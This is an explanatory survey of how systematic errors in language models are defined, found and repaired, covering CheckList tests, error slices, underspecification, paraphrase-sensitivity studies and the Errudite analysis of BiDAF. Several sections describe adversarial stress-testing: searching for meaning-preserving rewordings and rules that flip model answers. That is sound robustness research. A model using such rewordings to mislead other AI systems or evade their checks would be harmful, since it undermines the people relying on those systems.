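# Systematic errors in language-processing models: how they are defined, found, diagnosed and repaired

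## What counts as a bug in a trained language model

Developers train a language model instead of writing it line by line. They collect examples of text paired with the answers they want, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output fits the examples. Such models sort reviews by tone, filter abusive comments, translate and hold conversations. Their mistakes tend to cluster, so a model that is right 95% of the time can still get one recognisable kind of sentence wrong almost every time. Researchers who test these models call such a failure a bug, or a systematic error. Since 2018 the computer scientist Marco Tulio Ribeiro and various co-authors have published methods for finding and repairing bugs, and other groups have also worked on the problem.

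*Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a model that labels restaurant reviews positive or negative. When a diner calls the tacos "the bomb", slang for very good, the model marks the review negative.

If the model gets that one sentence wrong but handles the same phrase correctly when the diner is talking about burgers, ramen or pie, there is little to say about the error, since every learned model makes some mistakes. If it mislabels nearly all such sentences, the errors form a pattern that a person can describe, look for in other reviews and try to remove. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*. They write that one wrong output is enough to count as a bug in ordinary software testing, but a single mistake by a learned model is not.

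The review model is a classifier, which means it assigns each input one label from a fixed set. Its developers train it on some of their labelled examples and hold back the rest for testing, because a model can memorise its training examples without learning to label new ones correctly. The share of held-back examples it labels correctly is its held-out accuracy, which people usually use to compare models. However, held-out data comes from the same source as the training data, so it has the same gaps and accidental patterns.

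Coincidences in the data create shortcuts, simple cues that produce right answers on the available data but not in general. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, a textbook on building products around learned models, retells a story (probably a legend) about a neural network trained to spot tanks in photographs. All the tank pictures were taken on sunny days and all the others on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. It did very well on held-out pictures because they had the same link between tanks and sunshine.

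Developers can introduce shortcuts while trying to correct a bug. A common fix is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. If those examples are reviews that nearly always use "bomb" as slang for something good, the model may learn to treat the word as positive in any context and classify "The authorities found a bomb in the restaurant" as praise. When Murty and colleagues fine-tuned a model on reviews full of slang, its accuracy fell on a control set that used the same words in their ordinary sense. An error like this, which an update introduces on inputs the model used to handle correctly, is called a regression.

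### Where the definition comes from

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) made the word "bug" popular in this field but never defines it. The paper introduced CheckList, a method for testing language models with large numbers of short, purpose-written inputs, and it uses "bug" for the failures that the tests reveal. The nearest thing to a criterion is a rating scale from one of its user studies. Participants scored each failure they had found from 1 ("not a bug") through 3 (a bug worth investigating and fixing) to 5 (a bug that should keep any model out of production). The researchers conceded that these ratings have no "ground truth", but when they had someone who had written none of the tests rate the failures again, the totals were nearly the same. One extra rater is weak evidence, but the result suggests that severity is more than a matter of personal taste.

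Two years later, Murty and colleagues, including Ribeiro, described bugs as "systematic errors", citing the CheckList paper. When setting out their own method, they defined bugs more explicitly as behaviours "inconsistent with users' preferences or the 'ground truth'". The first description includes the idea of recurrence, which the second leaves out. Together, they give a usable definition of a bug as behaviour that conflicts with what users want or with the correct answer, and that recurs across a kind of input one can describe.

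Researchers have also used "bug" in other senses. In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) found that some reserve it for programming errors in the learning code, while others use it for test errors that are especially damaging or hard to explain. Their survey defines a bug as contamination in the learning or prediction process, such as wrong labels in the training data. By that definition, the trouble with "bomb" would be a symptom, and the bug would be whatever in the data produced it. Defining bugs by behaviour has a practical advantage, because a tester can establish that a commercial model has a bug without seeing its training data or internals.

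One consequence of the behavioural definition is that what counts as a bug depends partly on the user. Suppose a classifier must label the review "The food was good, service not so much" as positive or negative. No fact determines which label is right. "Positive" suits a guide to good cooking, while "negative" presumably suits a company that trains waiters, so a model that always follows the remark about service has a bug for the guide but not for the company. Murty and colleagues treated the choice as the user's. They labelled 500 reviews separately for food and for service, and checked whether a developer could make the model follow either one on request. An ordinary test set doesn't allow this choice, because each review has only one label.

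A bug also needs a description, and finding the right one takes work. Yang and colleagues follow a developer whose toxicity filter has flagged a few harmless comments that mention Muslims. The developer guesses that the filter treats text about Muslims unfairly in general, and needs many more such comments to check. A subset of inputs that share a property, as these comments do, is called a slice. Searching for the strings "muslim" and "islam" is a quick way to collect this slice, but it misses comments about Saudi Arabia or Turkish politics, which the filter may also treat unfairly. The researchers examined the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site for sharing model evaluations, and found 17 criteria for making slices, such as text length, language and question type. Nearly all of them came from existing labels or a few lines of code. People check the slices that are easy to compute,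 so they can miss a bug whose natural description concerns meaning, as with slang about food.

Finally, a bug can affect inputs that are missing from the held-out data, or too rare in it for the bug to show. Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models, fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Held-out accuracy was 92.7% for BERT and 94.8% for RoBERTa. About 18% of the held-out sentences contain some form of negation, and the models scored 91.5% and 93.9% on those, so they appeared to handle negation well. The researchers then ran behavioural tests, which pair inputs with a stated expectation about the output that the tester checks without looking inside the model. One test used sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". The failure rate, the share of cases on which the model did not meet the expectation, was 74.0% for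 BERT and 30.2% for RoBERTa.

The change of subject from film reviews, which the models were trained on, to airlines does not explain these failures. On short airline sentences with plainly positive or negative adjectives and verbs, the same two models failed 0.0% and 0.2% of the time.

### Error slices, a narrower idea

A second line of research starts from data and defines its target as a number. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* is a recent example. In that paper (2025) the starting point is a fixed model and a set of labelled examples kept out of training. A slicing function takes an example together with its correct label and returns 1 if the example belongs to the slice and 0 if it does not. The slice counts as an error slice if

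average loss on the slice > average loss on all the data + ε,

where loss is a measure of how wrong the predictions are and ε is a threshold that the researcher picks. The slice must also be as coherent as possible, so that a person can make sense of it. *Domino* (2022) has much the same apparatus, including a set drop in performance beyond which a slice counts as underperforming. *Distributionally robust self-supervised learning for tabular data* (2024) changes the comparison: the error rate on the slice has to be far above the rate for all examples with the same correct label. Its illustration is a collection of bird pictures, in which a classifier errs more often on water birds against a background of land than on water birds as a whole.

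A program can search for bugs using a definition like this, but not using the wider one. However, the narrower definition misses some bugs. BERT's accuracy on sentences with negation was 1.2 points below its overall accuracy, and a threshold low enough to flag that gap would also flag many harmless slices. A finer slice, such as praise with a negation several words earlier, might show a larger gap, but only if the film reviews contain enough sentences of that form. And because the definition compares accuracy on a slice with overall accuracy, a model that fails equally on everything has no error slices.

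An error slice can also exist without a bug in the model. If the people who labelled the data misread some slang, a model that reads it correctly will have a high error rate on the examples that contain it. Those examples meet the formula for an error slice, but the mistake is in the labels. An error slice is therefore good evidence of a bug, but someone still has to read the examples to check that the model is wrong.

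### The arithmetic of averages

Repairing a bug is different from raising held-out accuracy, whichever definition of a bug one uses. Suppose a model is tested on 10,000 held-out inputs. It is wrong on 80% of a slice of 100 inputs and on 5% of the other 9,900. That makes 80 errors in the slice and 495 elsewhere, so the model is 94.25% accurate overall even though it fails on most of the slice.

| | Errors in the slice (100 inputs) | Errors elsewhere (9,900 inputs) | Accuracy |
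|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80 | 495 | 94.25% |
| Bug repaired | 5 | 495 | 95.00% |
| General improvement, bug intact | 80 | 420 | 95.00% |

In the second row, the developers have reduced the slice's error rate to 5%, the same as on all other inputs. In the third, they have reduced the error rate on the other inputs from 5% to about 4.24%, but the model still gets four out of five slang reviews wrong. Both models score 95%, so nobody can tell them apart by score alone.

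The general rule is a weighted average. If the slice makes up a share *p* of the data, then

overall error = *p* × (error in the slice) + (1 − *p*) × (error elsewhere).

Here *p* is 0.01, so lowering the slice's error rate by one percentage point raises overall accuracy by 0.01 points, while lowering the error rate on the rest by one point raises it by 0.99. A team judged only on held-out accuracy has very little reason to work on the slice, unless the slice is much easier to improve.

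With fewer test inputs, the bug becomes hard to see. A held-out set of 1,000 would contain about ten examples from the slice. The standard error of the accuracy, roughly how much it would vary between random samples of that size, is about 0.74 points, and repairing the bug would raise accuracy by almost the same amount, 0.75 points. Looking at the slice on its own helps, but ten examples give only a rough estimate of its error rate, and Kästner warns against trusting accuracy figures for very small slices.

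The *p* in the formula is the slice's share of the test data, which may differ from its share in actual use. Suppose the model runs on an app for students, where one review in ten contains slang. With the same error rates as before, its accuracy there is 87.5%, but the developers still report 94.25%. If the test data contains no slang, *p* is zero and the reported accuracy is 95% both before and after the repair. It would still be 95% if the model got every slang review wrong.

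An error's importance also depends on more than its frequency. Kästner points out that people will forgive a voice assistant for misunderstanding "Add asafetida to my shopping list" sooner than "Call mom". The same chapter describes a cancer detector that never recognises one rare form of the disease but loses almost no accuracy as a result. An average over test examples weights them all equally unless someone decides to give a few of them more weight.

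### Equal scores, different behaviour

The table compares two invented models with the same accuracy but different bugs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that real training often produces such models. They call a training process underspecified when it could return many different models with about the same held-out performance. The model that developers get depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that fixes the model's starting values and other chance elements of training. If those models behave differently in use, developers can't use held-out accuracy to choose between them.

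For language, the group trained the large version of BERT from scratch five times on the same text, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one 20 times, again changing only the seed, which gave 100 models. One task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on held-out data from the same genres as the training set.

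The group next ran the models on stress tests, sets of inputs built to expose particular shortcuts. In the training data, for instance, when two sentences share many words, the first usually implies the second. A test set called HANS contains pairs for which this pattern fails, like "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". Other tests added spelling mistakes or the empty phrase "and true is true". On most of the tests, the 100 models' scores varied far more than on held-out data, where they were all within one point of each other. The rank correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on HANS was only 0.07, close to zero. It reached 0.43 on one of the spelling tests, so models with better held-out scores did tend to handle typos better. For most of the other shortcuts, choosing the model with the best held-out score would have been little better than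 choosing at random.

A second experiment tested for stereotypes in models that rate how similar two sentences are. The researchers compared each model's rating for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its rating for "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking". A model that does not link the profession to either sex should show no difference on average. Across many professions, the differences correlated with the actual share of women in each job, from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others. All the models did about equally well on the rating task, agreeing with human judgements at between 0.87 and 0.90, so accuracy did not depend on relying heavily on the stereotype.

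This affects whether a repair lowers accuracy. Sometimes a shortcut does improve a model's score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Ink was a good predictor in that data, so a model that ignored it would have scored lower. When a task is underspecified, however, a model without the shortcut can score as well as one with it. The bug can then be removed without lowering accuracy, but for the same reason, accuracy will not show that it is gone. BERT, with 340 million parameters, is small by present standards, so the exact spreads may not carry over to current models, but the argument about what a held-out score can distinguish does not depend on model size.

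### Can a model without a specification have bugs?

Kästner recommends "avoiding the term model bug" because models lack the kind of specification that defines a bug in an ordinary program. A function that returns the date after a given date must return the next day in the Gregorian calendar, so a wrong date for even one input is a bug, whether or not anyone fixes it. Nobody has a specification like this for "the review is positive" or "the scan shows cancer". Developers turn to machine learning because they cannot write the rules down, and they accept in advance that some answers will be wrong. On this view, one should ask whether a model fits its purpose, not whether it is correct, and talk about fit or accuracy. The same applies to Newton's laws, which fail near the speed of light but work very well at everyday speeds.

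The definition used here already addresses part of Kästner's complaint, which is largely that a single wrong prediction is no reason to reject a model. Under this definition, a single wrong prediction is not a bug.

The lack of a specification is a harder problem, and the usual reply is that a specification can be partial. No one can write a rule that correctly classifies every review, but it is easy to state that "The food is not poor" should not be classified as negative, or that a tweet to an airline should get the same sentiment label when the destination changes from Cuba to Canada. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, call a test the "fundamental unit of specification" in their system. A test is an input, or a pair of inputs, with an expectation, which may name the right output, rule out a wrong one, or only require that two inputs receive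 the same answer. D'Amour and colleagues borrow the word "contract" for an explicit statement of how a model should behave, and a stress test can show that the model violates it.

Kästner accepts most of this. Later in the same chapter, the book describes behaviours as partial specifications and recommends testing for them, and Kästner also co-wrote *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, which is about finding systematic problems behind individual errors. The remaining disagreement is largely about vocabulary. "Fit" describes a whole model, which can suit its purpose well overall while failing at one thing that matters to somebody. Calling that failure a "bug" singles it out and encourages people to reproduce it, repair it and test again. But the word also suggests that a program which passes all its tests works correctly, and that is badly misleading for language models.

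Commercial sentiment services passed simple fairness checks by Ribeiro and colleagues, correctly treating sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but the researchers wrote that this did not make the services fair. When Ribeiro and Lundberg started a wider search from similar tests that had found nothing wrong, they soon found that one of the same services, Microsoft's, classified "I am a racial minority" as negative.

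## Small rewordings that change a model's answer

A model that answers a question correctly may get it wrong when someone rewords it slightly. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a way to search for such failures and write each recurring one as a find-and-replace rule, such as "change *color* to *colour*". The rule describes the bug by identifying the inputs that cause it, and anyone can apply the rule to new sentences to produce more of these inputs, even if the held-out data contains none.

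The researchers tried the method on models that answer questions about a paragraph (reading comprehension), models that answer questions about a picture (visual question answering), and models that label film reviews positive or negative. The search needs only a model's outputs.

### Finding a paraphrase that changes the answer

The search first needs sentences that mean the same as the original, which Ribeiro and colleagues got from machine translation. Their program translates an English sentence into Portuguese and French, translates the results back, and scores each possible English sentence by combining the probabilities that the two back-translators give it. A candidate scores well only if it fits the translations and is plausible English.

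In the slides for their talk, Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this by translating "Good movie!" into Portuguese ("Bom filme!") and French ("Bon film!"). When these are translated back into English, "Good movie" has a probability of 0.35, "Good film" 0.34, "Great movie" 0.1 and "Movie good" 0.001.

These probabilities are not comparable between sentences, because a sentence with many good paraphrases has to share the total among them. When the input is the single word "good", the program returns "good" with probability 0.7 and "great" with 0.2. Swapping "good" for "great" therefore gets 0.2 here but only 0.1 in the longer sentence. To correct for this, the researchers divide by the probability of getting the original sentence back:

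similarity = min(1, P(paraphrase | original) ÷ P(original | original)).

The swap now scores about 0.29 in both cases (0.1 ÷ 0.35 and 0.2 ÷ 0.7).

A paraphrase counts as equivalent if its similarity is at least 0.0008. The researchers chose this cut-off because it best separated the pairs that crowd workers had judged equivalent from the rest. The cut-off is lenient, since a paraphrase can be 1,250 times less probable than the original and still pass. By the slides' figures, even "Movie good" would pass.

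The program feeds the paraphrases to the model and records any that pass the cut-off and change the answer. The researchers call such a paraphrase a semantically equivalent adversary, or SEA. In one example, a model given a picture answers "pink" to "What color is the tray?" but "green" to "What colour is the tray?" and "Which color is the tray?". It also answers "green" to "How color is tray?", but that question is useless as a test because it is ungrammatical.

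### From single flips to rules

Reading hundreds of these flips to find what they have in common is tedious, so the program turns each one into several candidate rules. If changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" flips the answer, the simplest rule is to replace "What" with "Which". The program also proposes rules that include the neighbouring word ("What color" becomes "Which color") or use a part of speech instead of a specific word ("What" before any noun becomes "Which").

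It then discards rules that often change a sentence's meaning. At least 90% of the sentences a rule produces must be equivalent to the originals, as measured by the similarity score. Replacing every "What" with "Which" fails this check because it turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?".

The program then builds a short list of the remaining rules for a person to read. It scores a list by adding up, for each sentence, the highest similarity score among the listed rules that flip it. Each sentence counts only once, so a rule that merely repeats another's flips adds nothing. Finding the list with the highest total would take too long, so the program repeatedly adds whichever rule raises the total most, which always reaches at least 63% of the best possible total. Finally, a person rejects any rule that does not preserve meaning. The rules that are left are called semantically equivalent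 adversarial rules, or SEARs.

| Model | Rule | Example | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | "is" after a question word → "'s" | "What's the oncorhynchus also called?": "chum salmon" becomes "keta" | 1% (70) |
| Reading comprehension | "?" → "??" | "How long is the Rhine??": "1,230 km" becomes "more than 1,050,000" | 3% (202) |
| Visual questions | "What" + noun → "Which" + noun | "Which color is the jet?": "gray" becomes "white" | 3.9% |
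| Visual questions | "color" → "colour" | "What colour is the tray?": "pink" becomes "green" | 2.2% |
| Film reviews | "is" → "was" | "Ray Charles was legendary": positive becomes negative | 4% |

The wrong answer about the Rhine is the population of Cologne, which appears in the same paragraph. The picture model has trouble with "Which" because every question in its training data began with "What", "Where", "When", "Who", "Why" or "How". The researchers suspect that the weakness with "colour" comes from mostly American data.

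The percentages in the table can make a bug look milder than it is. Nie (2019), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models (ACL 2018)*, a reading-group post about the paper, reports an objection from the discussion. If only 2.2% of the questions contain the word "color", a rule that flips 2.2% of answers succeeds every time it applies.

### Comparing the search with people

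Ribeiro and colleagues first compared their automatic paraphrases with ones that people wrote. They showed 100 questions about pictures and 100 film reviews, all of which the models had handled correctly, to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Three workers saw each item. They had ten attempts to reword it so that the model's answer changed but the meaning stayed the same, and saw the effect of each attempt. A separate group rated how close the rewordings were to the originals.

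The workers produced a valid adversary for 34% of picture questions and 25% of reviews. The program's top-scoring paraphrase did about as well, at 36% and 26%. Having workers choose from the program's five best candidates raised the rates to 45% and 33%.

People and the program found different rewordings. People changed about 18 characters per picture question on average, compared with about 6 for the program. One worker expanded "How many suitcases?" to "How many suitcases are sitting on the shelf?", which the program could not have done because it had no access to the picture.

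The second study had 26 participants, all students, graduates or professors who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or language processing. For each task, they had about 15 minutes to write find-and-replace rules that would cause as many errors as possible while preserving meaning, and they submitted up to ten. They then judged 20 of the program's rules, and the researchers counted at most the first ten that each participant accepted.

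The program's rules flipped 14.2% of correct answers on picture questions and 10.9% on reviews, compared with 3.0% and 3.3% for the participants' own rules. Participants also judged rules faster than they wrote them, taking 10.1 minutes instead of 16.9 for picture questions and 5.4 instead of 12.9 for reviews, although these times exclude the computing needed to generate the rules. The human check was still necessary, since participants accepted on average about 17 of the 20 rules for reviews but fewer than 9 of the 20 for picture questions.

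### Repairing the models

A rule can rewrite any sentence it matches, so it can also produce training data. The researchers used only the rules that at least 20 of the 26 participants had accepted, 4 for picture questions and 16 for reviews. They applied these rules to the training examples, added the altered copies to the training set with their original answers, and retrained both models.

To check the repair, they applied the same rules to held-out inputs that the model answered correctly in their original wording. Before retraining, each model got 12.6% of the reworded inputs wrong. Retraining cut this to 1.4% for picture questions and 3.4% for reviews. Accuracy on ordinary held-out inputs changed little, falling from 55.6% to 54.3% on picture questions and rising from 77.9% to 78.7% on reviews. Retraining with a different random seed can cause changes of that size, so accuracy alone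 would not have shown that the repair worked.

The same rules produced both the new training examples and the test of the repair, so the result does not show whether the models also became more consistent under other rewordings.

### What the search misses

The search detects only inconsistent answers, as do CheckList's invariance tests, which require an answer to stay the same. If a model gives the same wrong answer to every version of a question, neither method detects the error.

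A medical model that answers consistently when questions are reworded may still make little use of the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, tested models that answer questions about chest X-rays. On questions about whether a finding was present, Google's MedGemma-27B changed its answer under rewording less often than the smaller MedGemma-4B, with flip rates of 9.4% and 18.2%. But when the X-ray was replaced with a blank grey image, the larger model gave the same answer as before 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the smaller one. Some of the larger model's consistency probably came from relying less on the image. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, found something similar with questions about tissue slides. SlideChat, the most consistent of the four systems they tested with reworded questions, scored 74.8% with the slide and 74.4%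 without it.

Training a model only to answer paraphrases alike can teach it to give the same answer to every question, as happened in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026). When the researchers also rewarded correct answers, rewording a question changed the model's answer 69.6% less often.

The similarity score is another weak point. Ribeiro and colleagues list rules that scored well enough to pass but that people rejected, such as one that turns "Where are the water bottles?" into "Where is the water bottles?". Translation also tends to keep a sentence's structure, so the search misses freer rewordings, and translation was too inaccurate on long texts to use beyond single sentences. It is also not always clear what "equivalent" means. Changing "is" to "was" changes the time a sentence refers to, and the two versions count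 as equivalent here only because the change should not affect whether a review is favourable.

### Paraphrase sensitivity in current models

The models in the 2018 study were small, and each did one task. Today's large language models learn from far more varied text. Rewording a question usually changes their average accuracy only a little, but studies from 2025 and 2026 find that it changes many individual answers.

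Part of the sensitivity that earlier studies reported came from how the answers were scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran seven models under 12 different sets of instructions. They first scored Gemma-2, an open model from Google, by comparing the probabilities it gave to the answer options on a science test. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model marked the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. They concluded that models are steadier than people had believed. Yet when human markers checked a sample of 300 questions, only 73% had the same result under all 12 sets of instructions.

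In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on reworded factual and mathematical questions. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five points. One small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, scored 16.9% on a set of factual questions in their original wording, and the same when the researchers took each question's most common result (correct, incorrect or no attempt) across the paraphrases. Yet the two results differed for 23% of the questions, with gains on some cancelling losses on others. Larger models, and models that reason at length before answering, were more consistent, but their results still varied with the wording.

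The paper *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents an IBM tool with 68 ways of altering text, including contractions and British spellings. The same cancellation occurred with one of them, a fixed rule that swaps easily confused words such as "their" and "there". It changed about fifty answers on each model tested but left accuracy almost unchanged.

Ordinary paraphrases may lower accuracy less than messy typing does. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest drop in accuracy from each type of change, averaged over six multiple-choice tests. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.38 points to paraphrases and 6.49 to typos, odd spacing and similar noise. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 5.66 and 9.32 points respectively. Another language model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers suggest that this may have made the questions easier by standardising their wording.

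Searching deliberately for rewordings that cause errors finds more failures. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write paraphrases, rewarding it when a rewording kept the meaning but led a question-answering model into error. Of the factual questions GPT-5 had answered correctly, it got about 10% wrong after one paraphrase and 26% wrong on at least one of five. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 40% and 87%. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since a model whose answers vary from run to run is more likely to make at least one mistake in five tries than in one.

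*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how much rewording an instruction changes a model's answers beyond the variation due to chance. The study gave 25 models that grade text, called judges, the same instruction twice as well as a reworded version. When Claude Opus 4.7 rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, it gave the same rating 91.6% of the time if the instruction was identical and 73.6% if it was reworded. Among judges whose ratings were steady enough when the instruction was repeated, rewording reduced agreement by 18 points on this task and by between 3 and 6 points on three others. Nobody independently checked that the paired instructions had exactly the same meaning, so differences in meaning could explain part of the gap.

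Retraining on paraphrases still helps, and Yu and colleagues tested it more widely than the 2018 study did. They fine-tuned another model, Qwen3-8B, on their paraphrases and tested it on their own rewordings and on those from several other models. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the test paraphrases, the share of questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly in every version rose from 5.7% to 18.3%, while the share it answered correctly in at least one version fell from 42.0% to 36.0%. The model therefore became more consistent, but it lost some answers it had previously got right only under certain wordings.

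## Testing a suspected cause of reading-comprehension errors

A paraphrase rule picks out inputs on which a model fails, but it does not explain the failures. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) treated explanation as a separate step that needs its own evidence. Their program, also called Errudite, is for grouping a model's errors and testing ideas about their causes. The paper's main example is an idea about the question-answering model BiDAF that several specialists held and that turned out to be mostly wrong.

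BiDAF answers a question about a paragraph by copying a stretch of text from it. Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues described the model in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016) and tested it on SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The model compares each word of the question with each word of the paragraph. It then estimates the probability that the answer starts at each word of the paragraph and the probability that it ends there, and returns the stretch whose start and end probabilities have the highest product.

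One SQuAD question is "Who created the 2005 theme for Doctor Who?" According to the paragraph, John Debney arranged the theme in 1996, and Murray Gold provided a new arrangement when the series returned in 2005. BiDAF answers "John Debney". It seems to have detected that the question asks for a person but picked the wrong one. Wu and colleagues call the rival name a distractor, and four of the ten specialists in their study independently suggested that distractors often mislead BiDAF. This fits Seo and colleagues' finding that the model represents the question word "who" close to personal names such as Thomas and Elway. But the error could also occur because finding Murray Gold may require combining two sentences, and BiDAF may be bad at that.

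Wu and colleagues propose three principles for deciding between such explanations:

1. Define the group of errors precisely enough for someone else to reproduce it. "Questions of more than 20 words" will do, but "long questions" will not.
2. Search the whole dataset for inputs of that kind, and count the model's successes on them as well as its errors.
3. Test the supposed cause by editing the input and running the model again.

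### Sorting errors by hand

Researchers usually look for causes by reading a sample of wrong answers and sorting them into categories. Wu and colleagues surveyed ten papers that did this and found samples of 50 to 200 errors, with a mean of 85.5. Such samples often cover less than 5% of a model's errors. Seo and colleagues read 50 errors made by the model BiDAF. They attributed half to imprecise answer boundaries, as when the model answered "1 to 7" instead of "articles 1 to 7", and only one to the need to combine several sentences. One case in 50 is weak evidence of how common such errors are, since their true share could be close to zero or as high as about 10%.

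A larger sample would not help if readers understand the categories differently. Wu and colleagues asked ten people who had built reading-comprehension models to read Seo and colleagues' error analysis and write queries that would find every error of two of its types. On average, the participants rated the accuracy of their queries for the boundary category at 4.8 out of 5. Yet the groups those queries produced ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of BiDAF's errors. One participant got 13.8% by requiring a high overlap with the correct answer, and another got 22.1% by including answers that were off by at most two words at each end.

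They were less confident about errors that involve several sentences (2.8 out of 5). Their versions of that group covered 13.5% of errors on average, compared with 2% in the original sample. A third category, "paraphrase problems", confused them even though Wu and colleagues supplied the query. Some thought it meant that the question and the relevant sentence use different words, while others thought it meant that the model's answer rewords the correct answer.

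The study shows how loosely the original paper described its categories, but not how often people would disagree when labelling the same errors by hand, because nobody in the study did this labelling. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *DoVer*. They reviewed 29 failures by teams of AI agents, for which earlier annotators had marked the step where each team went wrong. Ma and colleagues considered 14 of the 29 labels uncertain, and in 7 of those 14 cases they found no clear error at the marked step.

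Language models can now do the sorting, which removes the limit on sample size. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) describes such a system and reports that a second model, acting as a judge, agreed with its labels 92% of the time. That result doesn't show that people would agree with the labels. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), independent raters did not reproduce a model's decisions about which individual answers showed one type of reasoning failure. The totals for each type may still be roughly right, since raters can disagree about single cases and arrive at similar counts, but a developer who wants to know why a particular answer went wrong needs a reliable label for that answer.

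### Counting the successes

To test the idea about distractors, Wu and colleagues wrote it as a five-line query. In words, it selects a question if:

- the correct answer is a named entity, a category that here includes people, organisations, dates and numbers;
- the paragraph contains more words of that type than the correct answer does, so there is at least one distractor (this condition takes two lines);
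- BiDAF's answer has the same type as the correct one;
- BiDAF's answer has no words in common with the correct one.

Wu and colleagues searched 10,570 SQuAD questions, and their query returned 192 errors, 5.7% of all the errors BiDAF made. These errors all resemble the Doctor Who mistake because the query selects only errors that do, so they don't show that distractors make errors more likely. Testing that requires a comparison with the questions BiDAF got right, so the researchers applied the query's conditions one at a time and measured accuracy after each.

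| Questions | Answers exactly right |
|---|---|
| All questions | 68% |
| Correct answer is an entity | 80% |
| The paragraph also contains a distractor | 79% |
| BiDAF's answer also has the right type | 88% |

BiDAF's accuracy falls by one point when a distractor is present, and remains well above the model's average for all questions. If distractors were a general weakness, the drop should be larger.

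The comparison is imperfect because the 80% group includes the questions with distractors. If nine in ten entity questions had a distractor, for example, accuracy on the remaining tenth would have to be about 89% to produce the overall figure, and distractors would look more harmful. Comparing entity questions with and without distractors directly would resolve this.

The last condition was bound to raise accuracy, here to 88%, because an exactly correct answer almost always has the right type, so the condition removes wrong answers and hardly any correct ones. The 88% still helps show what kinds of error BiDAF makes. Out of 100 questions with a distractor, BiDAF answers 79 correctly, gives an answer of the wrong type to about 10, and gives a wrong answer of the right type to about 11. Some of those 11 answers overlap with the correct answer and are boundary errors, so picking the wrong entity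 of the right type accounts for at most about half of the errors on these questions.

### Removing the distractor

Distractors might still not have caused the 192 errors, since a paragraph can contain a rival name while something else causes the mistake. Wu and colleagues tested this with a counterfactual edit, which changes one feature of an input to see whether that feature caused the error. Their rule replaced BiDAF's wrong answer with the meaningless symbol "#" wherever it appeared in the paragraph. In the edited Doctor Who paragraph, "#" created an arrangement in 1996. Unlike the paraphrase rules in the earlier study, which had to preserve meaning, this rule deliberately deletes information, but it leaves the correct answer in place.

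BiDAF then answered 91 of the 192 questions correctly (48%). In 56 cases (29%) it gave a different wrong answer, nearly always another distractor. In the other 45 (23%) it chose the same text as before, even though that text now contained "#".

These results are consistent with the accuracy figures. The accuracy figures measure how often BiDAF goes wrong when a distractor is present, and they count against the claim that distractors often mislead it. The edit tests only errors that have already happened, and it supports the narrower claim that when BiDAF chooses the wrong entity of the right type, that entity's presence often contributed to the mistake. Study participants who had believed the broader claim gave it up or revised it after building similar groups.

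The narrower claim matters less to a developer because the 91 corrected answers are under 3% of BiDAF's errors. A repair that fixed all of them and changed nothing else would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point.

In this kind of test, correcting an obvious technical fault can still leave most of the errors attributed to it. Seo and colleagues blamed one of the 50 errors they examined on the way the program splits text into words. Asked when the chemist John Mayow died, BiDAF answered "1641-1679", because the program treats the two years as a single word and the model cannot return part of a word. Wu and colleagues found 26 errors that looked similar. A rule that puts spaces around the dash applied to 13 of them. With the rule in place, BiDAF got 4 right, gave the same answer with added spaces in 5, and gave a new wrong answer in 4.

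Another participant tested whether the wording of "why" questions leads BiDAF to copy too much text. Changing "Why" to "What is the reason that" in 151 questions shortened 46 answers and lengthened 6, but brought only 19 closer to the correct answer.

### What an edit can show about cause

If an edit changes the model's answer, its answer to that input depended on something in the edited text. Any stronger conclusion requires more evidence, as the distractor experiment illustrates.

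The rule replaced BiDAF's original answer with "#". Unless the model selected the "#", it had to give a different answer, which would now be correct if the right answer had been its second choice. The 48% therefore partly measures how often the right answer ranked second. It does not show why BiDAF originally selected the distractor, which could have been because of the name's type or the words around it. The 45 cases in which BiDAF selected the same stretch of text again suggest that the surrounding words mattered there, since the name was gone.

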